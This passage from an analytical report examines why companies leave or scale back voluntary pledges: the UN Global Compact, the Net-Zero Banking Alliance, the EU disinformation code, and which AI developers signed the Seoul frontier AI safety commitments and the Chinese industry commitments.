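Few companies seem to have withdrawn by letter in the Compact's first fifteen years. Larsen's figures imply about 4,700 departures of all kinds by the end of 2014. Rasche counted more than 5,800 expulsions by early December 2015, including at least 984 in 2015, which leaves roughly 4,800 by the end of 2014. Because the two estimates are so close, withdrawals and mergers are unlikely to account for a large share of departures. Both estimates are rough, however, and Rasche's total may include some companies that left at their own request.

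Volkswagen's withdrawal, which did attract attention, shows that a departure can look voluntary in the records but be close to an expulsion. The carmaker had joined in August 2002. The Volkswagen Group says it was "encouraged to withdraw" in November 2015, after regulators had caught it cheating on diesel emissions tests. Georg Kell, the Compact's founding executive director and later the spokesperson for Volkswagen's sustainability council, called the same event a "removal".

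Volkswagen kept reporting in line with the Compact's requirements for the five years it was outside, although it was not allowed to use the logo. Its chief executive asked to rejoin in November 2020, and the Compact took the company back. Volkswagen said that participation is an important criterion for investors and asset managers deciding whether to buy its shares and bonds. This is the company's own account, but its continued reporting lends it some support. Most small companies have no bondholders to reassure, so they have much less reason to return after a delisting.

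The UN Global Compact requires more of returning companies than of new ones. Under the Compact's reporting policy, a delisted company must submit a completed questionnaire or a sustainability report before it can rejoin. Rasche proposed a similar requirement for every newcomer. A company delisted for not paying must also pay for the next twelve months in advance.

Rasche's proposal would have some support if returning companies were less likely to drop out than first-time members. This evidence would not be conclusive, because companies that join twice are probably keener on membership than most.

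### The fee and the new calendar

The required annual contribution could raise or lower the dropout rate. It should discourage companies that would have signed a free letter without much thought, so fewer of those that join should drop out later. But the yearly invoice also gives every member a reason to reconsider. Participation nearly doubled in the five years to 2025, which suggests that the fee hasn't deterred large numbers of companies. But the Compact was also expanding its programmes for small companies during those years, and participation might have grown faster without a fee. The recorded reasons for delisting can't show which effect on dropout is stronger, because a company that has lost interest may neither pay nor report, and the Compact could remove it on either ground.

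The evidence is clearer that the reporting calendar matters. Under the rule in the UN Global Compact's *Is there a penalty for failure to submit the 2024 CoP?*, companies that had not filed their 2024 report by 31 December 2024 were delisted on 1 January 2025. The list of delisted participants then grew quickly. An undated copy of the list, with 19,165 names, falls between the two dated copies. If it comes from 2025, the list gained about 3,000 names around the first January removal and 1,500 around the second.

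A shorter grace period should produce a large first removal followed by a smaller one. Companies that could have stayed another year under the old rules went at once, so two years' worth of dropouts left together. This would mean the jump has little to do with companies losing interest in the Compact. Some may also have left because they didn't have the figures needed for the standard questionnaire, for which the Compact has published data since 2023. In 2025 the Compact let companies upload a sustainability report instead, but this would mainly have helped those that already had one.

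The next removal, due on 1 January 2027, will help show whether the shorter grace period explains the jump. If it does, the list should grow by closer to 1,500 names than 3,000.

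## Why do large companies walk out of pledges they once advertised?

Most companies that leave the UN Global Compact stop reporting and wait for the Compact to remove them. A well-known bank or online platform can't leave unnoticed, so when one leaves, its managers have usually made a deliberate decision to do so. From December 2024, several of the world's largest banks resigned from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which closed ten months later. In January 2025, the largest online platforms stayed in the EU's code against disinformation but dropped almost a third of the measures they had promised.

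### The rise and end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The alliance started in April 2021 under UNEP FI, a partnership between the UN Environment Programme and financial companies. Member banks promised to cut the greenhouse gas emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, with removals balancing any emissions that remained. They also had to set targets for 2030, usually within 18 months of joining.

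According to UNEP FI's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Update* (2024), the alliance grew from 43 banks to 144 in three years, and 97 percent of the 122 banks whose deadline had passed had set targets. Shortly before the first resignations, UNEP FI listed 145 member banks in 44 countries, with 41 percent of the world's banking assets. The same page carried endorsements from bank chiefs, including the head of UBS, who called the bank "proud to be a founding member".

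Goldman Sachs was the first of the six largest American banks to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, on 6 December 2024, as BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates* recounts. The other five followed within 32 days.

| When they left | Banks | When they had joined |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs | October 2021 |
| 20 December | Wells Fargo | October 2021 |
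| Late December | Citigroup, Bank of America | April 2021 |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley | April 2021 |
| 7 January | JPMorgan Chase | October 2021 |
| Mid-January | TD, Bank of Montreal, National Bank of Canada, CIBC, Scotiabank | October 2021 |
| Early 2025 | Royal Bank of Canada | October 2021 |
| February | Macquarie (Australia) | October 2021 |
| By about March | Nomura, Sumitomo Mitsui and, reportedly, Mitsubishi UFJ (Japan) | June to October 2021 |
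| July | HSBC | April 2021 |
| August | Barclays, UBS | April 2021 |

All 19 of these banks had joined the alliance in its first seven months. In the UN Global Compact, by contrast, late joiners are more likely to leave. Large banks joined the climate alliance early, when governments were preparing for the November 2021 Glasgow climate summit, and were also the most exposed when American politics changed.

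In early 2025, after Macquarie had left, Climate Home News' *The world’s biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis* counted 135 remaining members. The alliance had lost less than a tenth of its banks, but those that left included every big lender in the United States. Ten of the first 11 to leave were among the 21 largest financiers of fossil fuels since the Paris Agreement of 2015, according to *The NZBA’s moment of truth* by the campaign group BankTrack.

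In April 2025 the alliance dropped its requirement that banks align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Departures stopped for a while (Trade Treasury Payments, 2025), but HSBC resigned in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. On 27 August the steering group asked members to vote on replacing the membership organisation with published guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

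The 19 banks in the table made up only 13 percent of the list from late 2024. Others may have left with less publicity, but most members probably stayed until the vote. The alliance's guidance remains public, so any bank can now use it without joining. Outsiders can no longer be excluded, but politicians also have no list of members to attack.

### What reasons did the banks give?

The American banks said very little about why they left. Wells Fargo offered no explanation, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Says It’s Quitting Climate-Banking Group* (2024). JPMorgan also gave no reason but mentioned "pragmatic solutions", according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). Macquarie said the alliance had helped banks make their first plans and that, now this was done, Macquarie would leave "like many peers". This announcement came 367 words into a 408-word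 press release, according to RenewEconomy's *War on woke banks*.

Republican politicians had given the banks a strong reason to leave. Some lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell or whom they serve. A prosecutor could treat a joint promise by rival banks to lend less to oil companies as a cartel. The banks had a reasonable defence, because each one set its own targets and chose its own borrowers. But even a bank that wins such a case has to pay lawyers and hand over its emails, and Republican officials had already opened investigations and sued financial companies over climate policies.

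Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024, and Goldman left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance a month later. GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* reports that climate groups linked the timing to the coming inauguration. MPA's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance* describes a letter of 31 December in which the head of the alliance's secretariat acknowledged the difficult political environment and predicted that more American banks would leave.

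The banks may also have wanted to lend more to oil and gas companies than their targets allowed. Two months before it resigned, Morgan Stanley announced that it would base its targets on warming of 1.5 to 1.7°C, which BankTrack regarded as giving up the alliance's main goal. But the alliance dropped the 1.5°C requirement in April, and large banks were leaving again by July. If the cost of meeting the standard had been their main problem, the looser rule should have kept more of them. A looser rule does much less for a bank that fears lawsuits, because the accusation is that the banks acted together with competitors.

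Insurers had quit a similar alliance two years earlier. The UN-convened Net-Zero Insurance Alliance had about 30 members when the German reinsurer Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risks. Zurich and Hannover Re followed in April. In May, the attorneys general of 23 American states wrote to members to question whether the alliance was legal, and Allianz, AXA and Swiss Re left within about two weeks. The alliance then loosened its rules, as the bankers' alliance later did, and closed in 2024. These European companies left while a Democrat was US president, so such an exodus can happen without Trump's election.

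### How one exit can trigger others

A bank may be unwilling to leave first but happy to leave fifth. The first to go gets most of the bad publicity, so leaving becomes easier as others leave. The remaining members also become easier targets for hostile politicians, and each exit suggests that another bank's lawyers consider the danger real. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter used the example of riots to show how a group's behaviour can depend on its members' thresholds, meaning how many others must act before each of them will.

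Suppose an alliance has ten banks, A to J. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other banks that must leave before it will. Bank A has a threshold of 0 and leaves regardless, B has a threshold of 1, C of 2, and so on up to J, with 9. A's exit meets B's threshold, B's exit then meets C's, and the exits continue until the alliance is empty.

Now suppose D is slightly more loyal, with a threshold of 4 instead of 3. A, B and C leave as before, but D and E both need a fourth exit before they will leave, so the sequence stops with seven banks still in the alliance. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Nine of the ten banks are identical in the two alliances, yet an outsider who saw ten banks leave one and three leave the other might conclude that the members of the second were much more committed.

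| Change to the example | Banks that leave |
|---|---|
| None: thresholds run from 0 to 9 | All ten |
| D's threshold is 4 instead of 3 | A, B and C |
| D's threshold is 4 and A's is 1 | None |
| D's threshold is 4, then a legal threat lowers every threshold by 1 | All ten |
| Banks ignore one another, and a legal threat outweighs the benefit of membership for five of them | Those five |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart in practice because in both, outsiders see several banks leave soon after the threat appears. In the fourth row, the legal threat alone would make only A and B leave, and their exits lead the other eight to follow. In the fifth, a common shock causes all the exits.

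The example also shows why loosening the rules may only delay further exits. If the alliance in the first row relaxes its standard after A, B and C have left, and this raises every remaining threshold by 1, D now needs four exits and the departures stop. If G then leaves for a private reason, such as a change of chief executive, D leaves too, followed by E and F. Seven banks have now left. H needs eight exits, so it stays, along with I and J.

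### Did the banks imitate one another?

The American departures look mostly like a response to a common shock. All six large banks faced the same election result and the same antitrust accusations, and all six left within nine weeks of the vote, so their departures can be explained without assuming that they copied each other. Three small American members, Amalgamated Bank, Areti Bank and Climate First Bank, stayed. They faced the same president but were less prominent targets, and at least one of them markets itself partly on its climate policy. This fits the fifth row of the table, in which only the most exposed banks leave.

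But the timing of the exits suggests some imitation. Wells Fargo left two weeks after Goldman, and four more banks left over the next 18 days. If the election alone had caused the exits, the other five banks would have had no obvious reason to wait until Goldman had gone. Still, banks make decisions at different speeds, and some may have decided to leave before 6 December and delayed the announcement.

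The Canadian banks are a better test because the American election did not change their government. GTR's *Top Canadian banks latest to pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* reports that five left within days of one another, less than two weeks after JPMorgan. TD and Bank of Montreal have large American businesses, so they had their own reasons to worry about Republican officials. National Bank of Canada has a much smaller American business but left in the same week, which suggests that it was watching its Canadian rivals. All six large Canadian banks had also joined in the same month, further evidence that they move together.

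Royal Bank of Canada stayed a little longer but soon left. ESG Today's *Canadian Banks Follow U.S. Peers Out of Net Zero Banking Alliance* reports that, while the bank was still a member, its chief executive said leaving would not show a lack of commitment to net zero. A member that says this is probably preparing to leave.

HSBC, Barclays and UBS resigned more than half a year after the election, so a sudden shock explains their departures less well. By then the alliance had lost the members these banks compete with for large international clients, so membership was probably worth less to them, as in the club model. But all three also have substantial business in the United States, and they may have taken longer to respond to legal pressure.

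American politics probably prompted the first banks to leave, and others probably followed their example. Many European banks stayed to the end, although BNP Paribas was reportedly reconsidering its membership that summer. European banks may have been reluctant to leave because clients, regulators and campaigners in Europe would have criticised them for it.

### Twitter leaves the EU's disinformation code

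The EU launched its Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. The 2022 version has 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, such as giving researchers data or showing users the work of fact-checkers. Platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and campaign groups signed it. According to the European Commission, signatories choose which commitments to take on.

Twitter agreed to the EU's strengthened disinformation code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. Early in 2023, it was the only major platform that failed to send a complete report, according to Time's *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*. Other platforms also fell short. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) examined the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter and found only partial compliance with the reporting duties.

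In May 2023 the EU commissioner Thierry Breton announced that Twitter had left the EU's voluntary code against disinformation. AP's *EU official says Twitter abandoned bloc’s voluntary pact against disinformation* (2023) quotes his warning that Twitter's "obligation" remained. Breton was referring to the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law. Its duties for the largest platforms, which would start that August, include assessing and reducing the risks their services create for society. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide revenue. The law would still apply to Twitter unless it gave up its European users.

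No other major platform followed Twitter. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were all still signatories 20 months later. In the threshold model, their thresholds were above one, so one company's departure was not enough to make them leave. The most likely cause of Twitter's departure is its change of owner, which did not affect the other platforms.

### Leaving part of a pledge

Signatories choose their commitments, so a company can also withdraw from part of the code. (The EU's later code for general-purpose AI also allows partial signing.) In January 2025 the four big companies filed new lists of the measures they would accept. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* compared the new lists with those from 2022 for 11 services. The campaign group, itself a signatory, counted a measure once for each service that subscribed to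 it.

| Company | Services | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bing, LinkedIn, Microsoft Advertising | 223 | 101 | −55% |
| TikTok | TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| Google | Search, YouTube, Google Advertising | 216 | 155 | −28% |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger | 292 | 253 | −13% |
| All four | 11 services | 845 | 581 | −31% |

The four companies dropped 264 subscriptions in all, 122 of them Microsoft's. All four remained members, however, so churn by the usual measure was zero. The Transparency Centre's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* still lists them among its 42 signatories. A count of members can therefore leave out most of a retreat if the regime lets members choose what they promise.

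The average service cut some kinds of measure much more than others.

| Kind of measure | Average per service, 2022 | Average per service, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Supporting researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Keeping advertising money from disinformation | 6.6 | 4.1 | −38% |
| Helping users to judge content | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
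| Preventing fake accounts and similar manipulation | 4.3 | 3.8 | −11% |
| Running, reporting on and monitoring the code | 32.3 | 28.0 | −13% |

More than half of the remaining measures are about running the code. Without those, the average number of measures per service fell 44 percent, from 44.5 to 24.8. The platforms therefore cut their promises about disinformation by more than the headline figure of 31 percent.

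Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn and Bing left the fact-checking chapter completely. Google described the commitments it dropped as not "relevant, practicable or appropriate" for its services. LinkedIn said the fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks, but its own 2024 risk assessment had rated election misinformation as likely, critical in severity and a high risk overall. Meta, which had announced on 7 January that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, kept most of the fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram but warned that it might reconsider.

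Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they cut their pledges on political advertising because they had banned such ads or soon would, leaving them nothing to label or archive. Google's ban was a response to another EU law on political advertising, which took effect in October 2025. Democracy Reporting International objects that companies still have to enforce a ban and report on it, and it had found political actors getting around TikTok's ban during the Romanian elections.

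A partial withdrawal draws less public criticism than a resignation. Twitter's exit brought a public rebuke from a commissioner, whereas a change to one line of a subscription form seldom makes the news. Formally dropping a measure is also more honest than staying subscribed to it and doing nothing, because the company is no longer failing to keep that commitment and outsiders can see what it no longer promises.

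### Why legal force can drive members away

The platforms revised their lists of commitments because the code was about to become part of the DSA. On 1 July 2025, the voluntary Code of Practice became a Code of Conduct under the act. Independent auditors now check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have chosen. If the auditors find a failing and recommend a remedy, the platform has a month to respond. The Commission can also use the code as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has done enough to reduce risks, as the act requires.

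An invented example shows why this would make companies drop measures. Suppose a platform gains 2 from subscribing to a measure, mainly in goodwill from regulators, and spends 5 carrying it out. Without audits, it can subscribe, do nothing and gain 2. Now suppose auditors would catch it 80 percent of the time, and that it would then lose 10 through legal trouble and bad publicity. Subscribing and doing nothing would bring an expected net loss of 6, and keeping the promise a net loss of 3. The platform would lose nothing by dropping the measure, so it drops it.

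Audits can also drive away a company that does what the pledge requires. Suppose the platform already carries out another measure for its own reasons, so subscribing to it adds no cost, but the measure's wording is vague and an auditor may read it differently. If there is a 30 percent chance of an adverse finding, subscribing brings an expected loss of 1. If clearer wording lowers that chance to 10 percent, subscribing brings an expected gain of 1.

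The platforms' explanations partly support both parts of this argument. LinkedIn cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped measures on media literacy and safe design, and called the terms too vague. TikTok (2025) refused a measure on using fact-checkers' work because it lacked "sufficient clarity", though it said it already used such work. It dropped another measure because the DSA already required the same thing and auditors already checked it. So a company that drops a measure has not necessarily stopped the activity.

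Democracy Reporting International thinks the worry about audits is weak, because many of the code's measures are more specific than the law. A platform that drops them will still have to show auditors that it is reducing the same risks in some other way. This argument seems right for measures that involve reporting numbers, such as how many people saw a media literacy campaign, but it is less convincing for a measure that commits a platform to "safe design practices". Companies may also prefer a less specific legal duty because they can more easily dispute what it requires.

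The companies also knew in 2022 that audits might come, because the preamble of the strengthened code stated that it aimed to become a code of conduct under the DSA. They still signed up to far more measures than they kept in 2025, possibly because the audits were years away, so they could gain goodwill immediately and decide later whether to keep the measures. In its *Statement on Platforms’ Reduced Commitments to the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), the EFCSN, a network of European fact-checkers, complained that platforms had accepted the measures while they were voluntary and retreated as the measures gained legal strength. It had found in 2024 that all the platforms fell short of their fact-checking promises. If companies had subscribed to measures they weren't carrying out, we would expect them to leave as audits approached.

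Legal force does not always have this effect. In the same month, platforms agreed to bring the EU's code on illegal hate speech into the DSA system. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* calls this contrast paradoxical. Platforms probably accepted the change because the law already required them to deal with illegal content, so the hate speech code added little to their duties. Most disinformation, however, is legal, and a promise to pay fact-checkers or fund research goes beyond what the DSA itself requires.

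*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by the Republican majority's staff on the House Judiciary Committee, argues that the disinformation code was not voluntary to begin with. It quotes internal Google emails from June 2023 in which staff wrote that they didn't "really have a choice" about taking part. The report is partisan and treats the whole code as censorship, but the emails are good evidence of how Google's staff saw the pressure. But by January 2025 Google evidently felt able to leave two chapters of the code, and a Commission official told Euronews (2025) that the Commission "cannot force them to stay in".

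The pressure on companies may have weakened. According to TikTok's notes of a 2021 meeting, which the committee obtained, a senior commissioner described the code as a stopgap until the EU had binding rules. Companies that joined to please regulators or to influence the coming law had less to gain from the code once the law was in force.

### Did the platforms imitate one another?

The companies that made cuts in January 2025 all had until 15 January to choose their commitments, according to EU DisinfoLab, a research group that studies disinformation. Because they shared a deadline, the timing of the cuts is not evidence of imitation. Google had told other signatories in December 2024 that it wanted to drop its financial support for fact-checkers, so Meta's announcement of 7 January can't have caused Google's decision, although it may have made that decision easier to defend.

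The size of the cuts also varied, from 9 percent at Messenger and WhatsApp to 57 percent at Microsoft Advertising. If the companies had mainly copied each other, their lists of promises should have become more alike. The approaching audit put pressure on all of them, and each seems to have responded according to how many promises it found hard to keep or to prove.

In its subscription form, however, TikTok accepted several fact-checking measures "on the condition that other Signatories providing similar services do likewise". Companies rarely state such a condition publicly. TikTok presented it as a way to share responsibility, but it also protects TikTok from paying for fact-checks while its competitors free ride.

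YouTube, which also hosts short videos, had left the fact-checking chapter by then. Read strictly, TikTok's condition may have been unmet from the start, yet TikTok stayed, and EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* still listed it under the chapter later in 2025. TikTok was probably waiting to see what Meta would do. If Meta left, TikTok would have an excuse to follow, which would leave no major platform committed to the main fact-checking measures. A single firm commitment from Meta could have the same effect as D's higher threshold in the example of the ten banks.

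One commitment failed because it depended on all the platforms taking part at once. They were supposed to fund an independent body that would decide which researchers could have sensitive data. All the platforms dropped the commitment, and TikTok explained that the industry was not making the necessary joint effort. Each company could truthfully say that the commitment was impractical as long as the others stayed out.

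### What did the companies do after leaving?

A company that drops a promise usually also stops reporting on it, so its later conduct is harder to track. In its report for 2026, TikTok answered "N/A" to questions about an advertising measure it left in 2025. The European Commission described the code as a meaningful benchmark for compliance with the Digital Services Act, but the platforms had chosen which questions to answer in their first reports under the new system, published in March 2026.

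The EFCSN found that LinkedIn relied on a single fact-checking partner for all of Europe after leaving the chapter. In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) compared the cooperation platforms had promised with what fact-checkers experienced, and concluded that the platforms had largely failed to provide the transparency they promised. Neither finding proves that withdrawal made the platforms perform worse, because the same platforms had performed poorly while fully subscribed.

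Twitter, now called X, was still bound by the law after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, against X. The fine concerned X's verification badges, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data, not its absence from the code, though the code does contain detailed measures on the last two subjects.

The banks mostly said that their climate policies would continue. Macquarie said its net zero plan would still guide its work, but that its strategy was changing to meet the requirements of clients and governments, according to ESG Today's *Macquarie Exits the Net Zero Banking Alliance*. The first 11 banks to leave also stayed in GFANZ, the wider coalition that had included the alliance, though GFANZ had loosened its own terms by then. Such statements are easy to make, so the banks' loans are better evidence of whether their policies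 continued.

A fair test would compare lending to fossil fuel companies by banks that left and similar banks that stayed, before and after the departures. Even then, an increase in lending by the banks that left would be hard to interpret. American banks left just as a new government began to encourage oil and gas production, and they might have lent more to producers even if they had stayed. Canadian banks that left within days of each other offer no comparison within Canada. The British banks may be more useful, because HSBC and Barclays left while other large British members had not announced plans to leave.

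Share prices raise a similar problem. Researchers could measure how a bank's shares moved on the day it resigned, as Barnett and King did for chemical accidents. A rise would suggest that investors saw membership as a legal risk, while a fall would suggest that they valued the pledge. But by the time JPMorgan resigned, five rivals had left and the alliance's staff had predicted further exits, so JPMorgan's share price probably already reflected its expected departure. Goldman's announcement on 6 December would be better to study because fewer investors can have expected it, although it followed years of speculation that the big American banks would leave.

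## Which AI developers signed the Seoul commitments, and which did not?

Most of the leading American AI developers are among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, but only three Chinese developers are. Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek did not sign. They may have refused, or they may not have been asked. The two governments do not appear to have published the names of the companies they approached. No AI developer seems to have resigned from the commitments, whereas several large banks resigned from their climate alliance, so outsiders can study only developers' choices about whether to join.

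### What did the companies promise?

The text, as archived by AGORA, has three "outcomes" and eight numbered paragraphs. The first outcome contains most of the substance and requires companies to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. A company must assess the risks before it deploys a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also describe its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

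Suppose a developer's threshold is a model that could give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon, and tests suggest that its new model can do this. The developer may add filters or restrict who can use the model, then release the model if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no measure reduces the risk enough, the developer has to stop. The developer sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, although it should consider outside evaluations and seek advice on thresholds from "trusted actors" such as its home government.

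The second outcome, on accountability, requires a company to give named roles and enough resources to this work. The third, on openness, requires it to publish how it is carrying out its promises, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. The company must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its models and its compliance, so it could meet this requirement by stating that no outsiders are involved.

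Each company had to publish its safety framework before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "the most advanced models". On a literal reading, a signatory whose best model trails the leaders has to publish a framework but may have no model to apply it to, so signing places the lightest burden on the developers that are furthest behind.

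The commitments have no fee, monitor, penalty or exit procedure, and they give the two governments no explicit power to remove a company. The text allows approaches to "evolve" as the science develops, provided the company publishes its reasons, so a developer that finds its promises too strict can weaken its framework and stay on the list instead of leaving. The online platforms did something similar when they dropped measures from the EU's disinformation code.

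### The twenty signatories

| Headquarters | First sixteen, May 2024 | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | None |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | None |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
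| France | Mistral AI | None |

The UK government described the first sixteen signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". This was generous, because Inflection, one of the sixteen, had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months earlier, and several of China's largest developers were absent. No British company is on the list, although Google DeepMind, which signed as part of Google, is based in London.

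The UK government's web page for the commitments dates the four additions to 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Unless they had agreed earlier, the four companies had only the weekend to publish a framework before the summit. As of June 2026 the page recorded no later changes, so by the churn formula four companies had joined in two years and none had left. However, the commitments have no exit procedure or monitor, so a company that had lost interest would probably still be listed.

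### How did the governments recruit them?

Britain and South Korea announced that they had "secured commitment" from the first sixteen companies, which suggests that officials approached them. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three could therefore sign without changing much. In the club model's terms, the sponsors set a standard θ that the best-known members already nearly met.

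The guest lists of the AI summits are the best public evidence of which companies the officials knew. Organisations attended the Seoul summit by invitation, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, lists 17 companies, 14 of which signed the commitments. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent took part but didn't sign, while Zhipu.ai and Inflection AI signed but aren't on the list. It is unclear whether officials asked their guests to sign or invited companies that had already agreed to.

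The earlier summit at Bletchley Park in Britain avoids this problem because it took place in November 2023, six months before the commitments. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes all of the sixteen first signatories except G42 and Zhipu.ai. Officials seem to have recruited mostly companies they had already met.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the commitments also approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, because they thought China's participation was critical. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doesn't name the companies. Only one Chinese developer signed in May 2024, so at least one other must have declined, hesitated or run out of time. That could have been MiniMax or 01.ai, which signed nine months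 later, so the report doesn't show that any Chinese company refused for good.

The British announcement stressed that the signatories came from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. A second developer from the Emirates helped show that range more than a tenth from the United States would have, which may be why some of the sixteen were well behind the leading developers. Announcing all sixteen together also meant that no company had to sign alone, which helps when a regime doesn't yet have enough members to draw in others.

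A day later, 14 companies joined a looser pledge at the same summit. The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) commits them to managing risks, working on watermarks for AI-generated content and supporting small businesses, but doesn't require them to set risk thresholds or publish a framework by a deadline. Eight of the 14 had also signed the frontier commitments. The other six were Adobe, Salesforce and four South Korean companies: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom.

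LG AI Research is the most interesting of the six because it builds its own large language models. It attended the summit and signed the business pledge, which mentions the frontier commitments. We can't tell from the record whether it refused to sign those stricter commitments or was never offered them, perhaps because officials thought its models were too weak to count as frontier AI.

### Seven absent developers

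| Developer | At Bletchley, 2023 | At Seoul, 2024 | Pledge signed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Yes | Yes | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 |
| Baidu | No | No | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 |
| ByteDance | No | No | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024, through its cloud business Volcano Engine |
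| DeepSeek | No | No | Chinese industry commitments, December 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | Not among the first signatories of the Chinese commitments |
| Apple | No | No | White House commitments, July 2024 |

None of the seven seems to have said publicly that it received an invitation to sign at Seoul, or that it turned one down.

Tencent is the company most likely to have refused to sign. It attended both the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the hosts wanted Chinese signatories, so someone probably asked it to sign. It may instead have needed more time or approval from officials in Beijing. The evidence that Alibaba refused is weaker, since it attended only Bletchley.

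Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in developers that did sign. Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi all back Zhipu.ai, according to Reuters' *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 companies*, and MLex reports that Alibaba and Tencent also back MiniMax. Owning shares in a start-up does not commit an investor to the start-up's promises. Investors might be content to let a start-up try out a foreign pledge while not signing it themselves, but there is no evidence that Alibaba or Tencent planned this.

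DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were young companies in May 2024, and few people outside China followed them, so the hosts may not have thought of them. Obscurity is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's absence when the list changed in February 2025, because the company had become world famous in the preceding weeks. Either nobody asked DeepSeek to join then, or it did not agree in time. Baidu and ByteDance were already large in 2024, but they appear on neither guest list, and nothing else indicates whether officials contacted them.

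Apple announced its own AI models for phones and computers in June 2024, a month after the Seoul commitments, so officials may not have counted it among frontier developers at the time. It signed the White House's voluntary commitments that July, so it probably did not object to such pledges in general.

Some developers could not have signed in May 2024 because they didn't exist yet. Safe Superintelligence started in June 2024, and Thinking Machines Lab announced itself in February 2025, after the list last changed. Unless the hosts resume recruiting, more and more developers will be missing from the list for this reason.

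### The Chinese industry commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The AI Industry Alliance, which launched the commitments, is an industry group with close ties to a government think tank under China's industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The signatories listed in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) include all three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, five of the six in the table above that did not, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime and two state telecoms groups.

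The Chinese companies made six promises: to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more open about their models and do safety research. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the text, because some of the wording is identical. But the Chinese companies promised less about the most severe risks than the Seoul signatories did, and more about ordinary security.

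| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Each company defines thresholds for intolerable risk | Each company defines "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If safeguards fail | No development or deployment | No promise to stop |
| What the company publishes | A safety framework, by February 2025 | Its safety measures and each model's abilities and limits, with no deadline |
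| Data and infrastructure | Protection of unreleased models | Checks for tampered training data, encryption, regular penetration tests |
| Models released for anyone to download | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Follow-up | None specified | CAICT asked for details by 15 March 2025 |

Singer suggests that thresholds may have looked too restrictive at a time when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The line on downloadable models would matter to DeepSeek and Alibaba, which offer some of their best models as free downloads.

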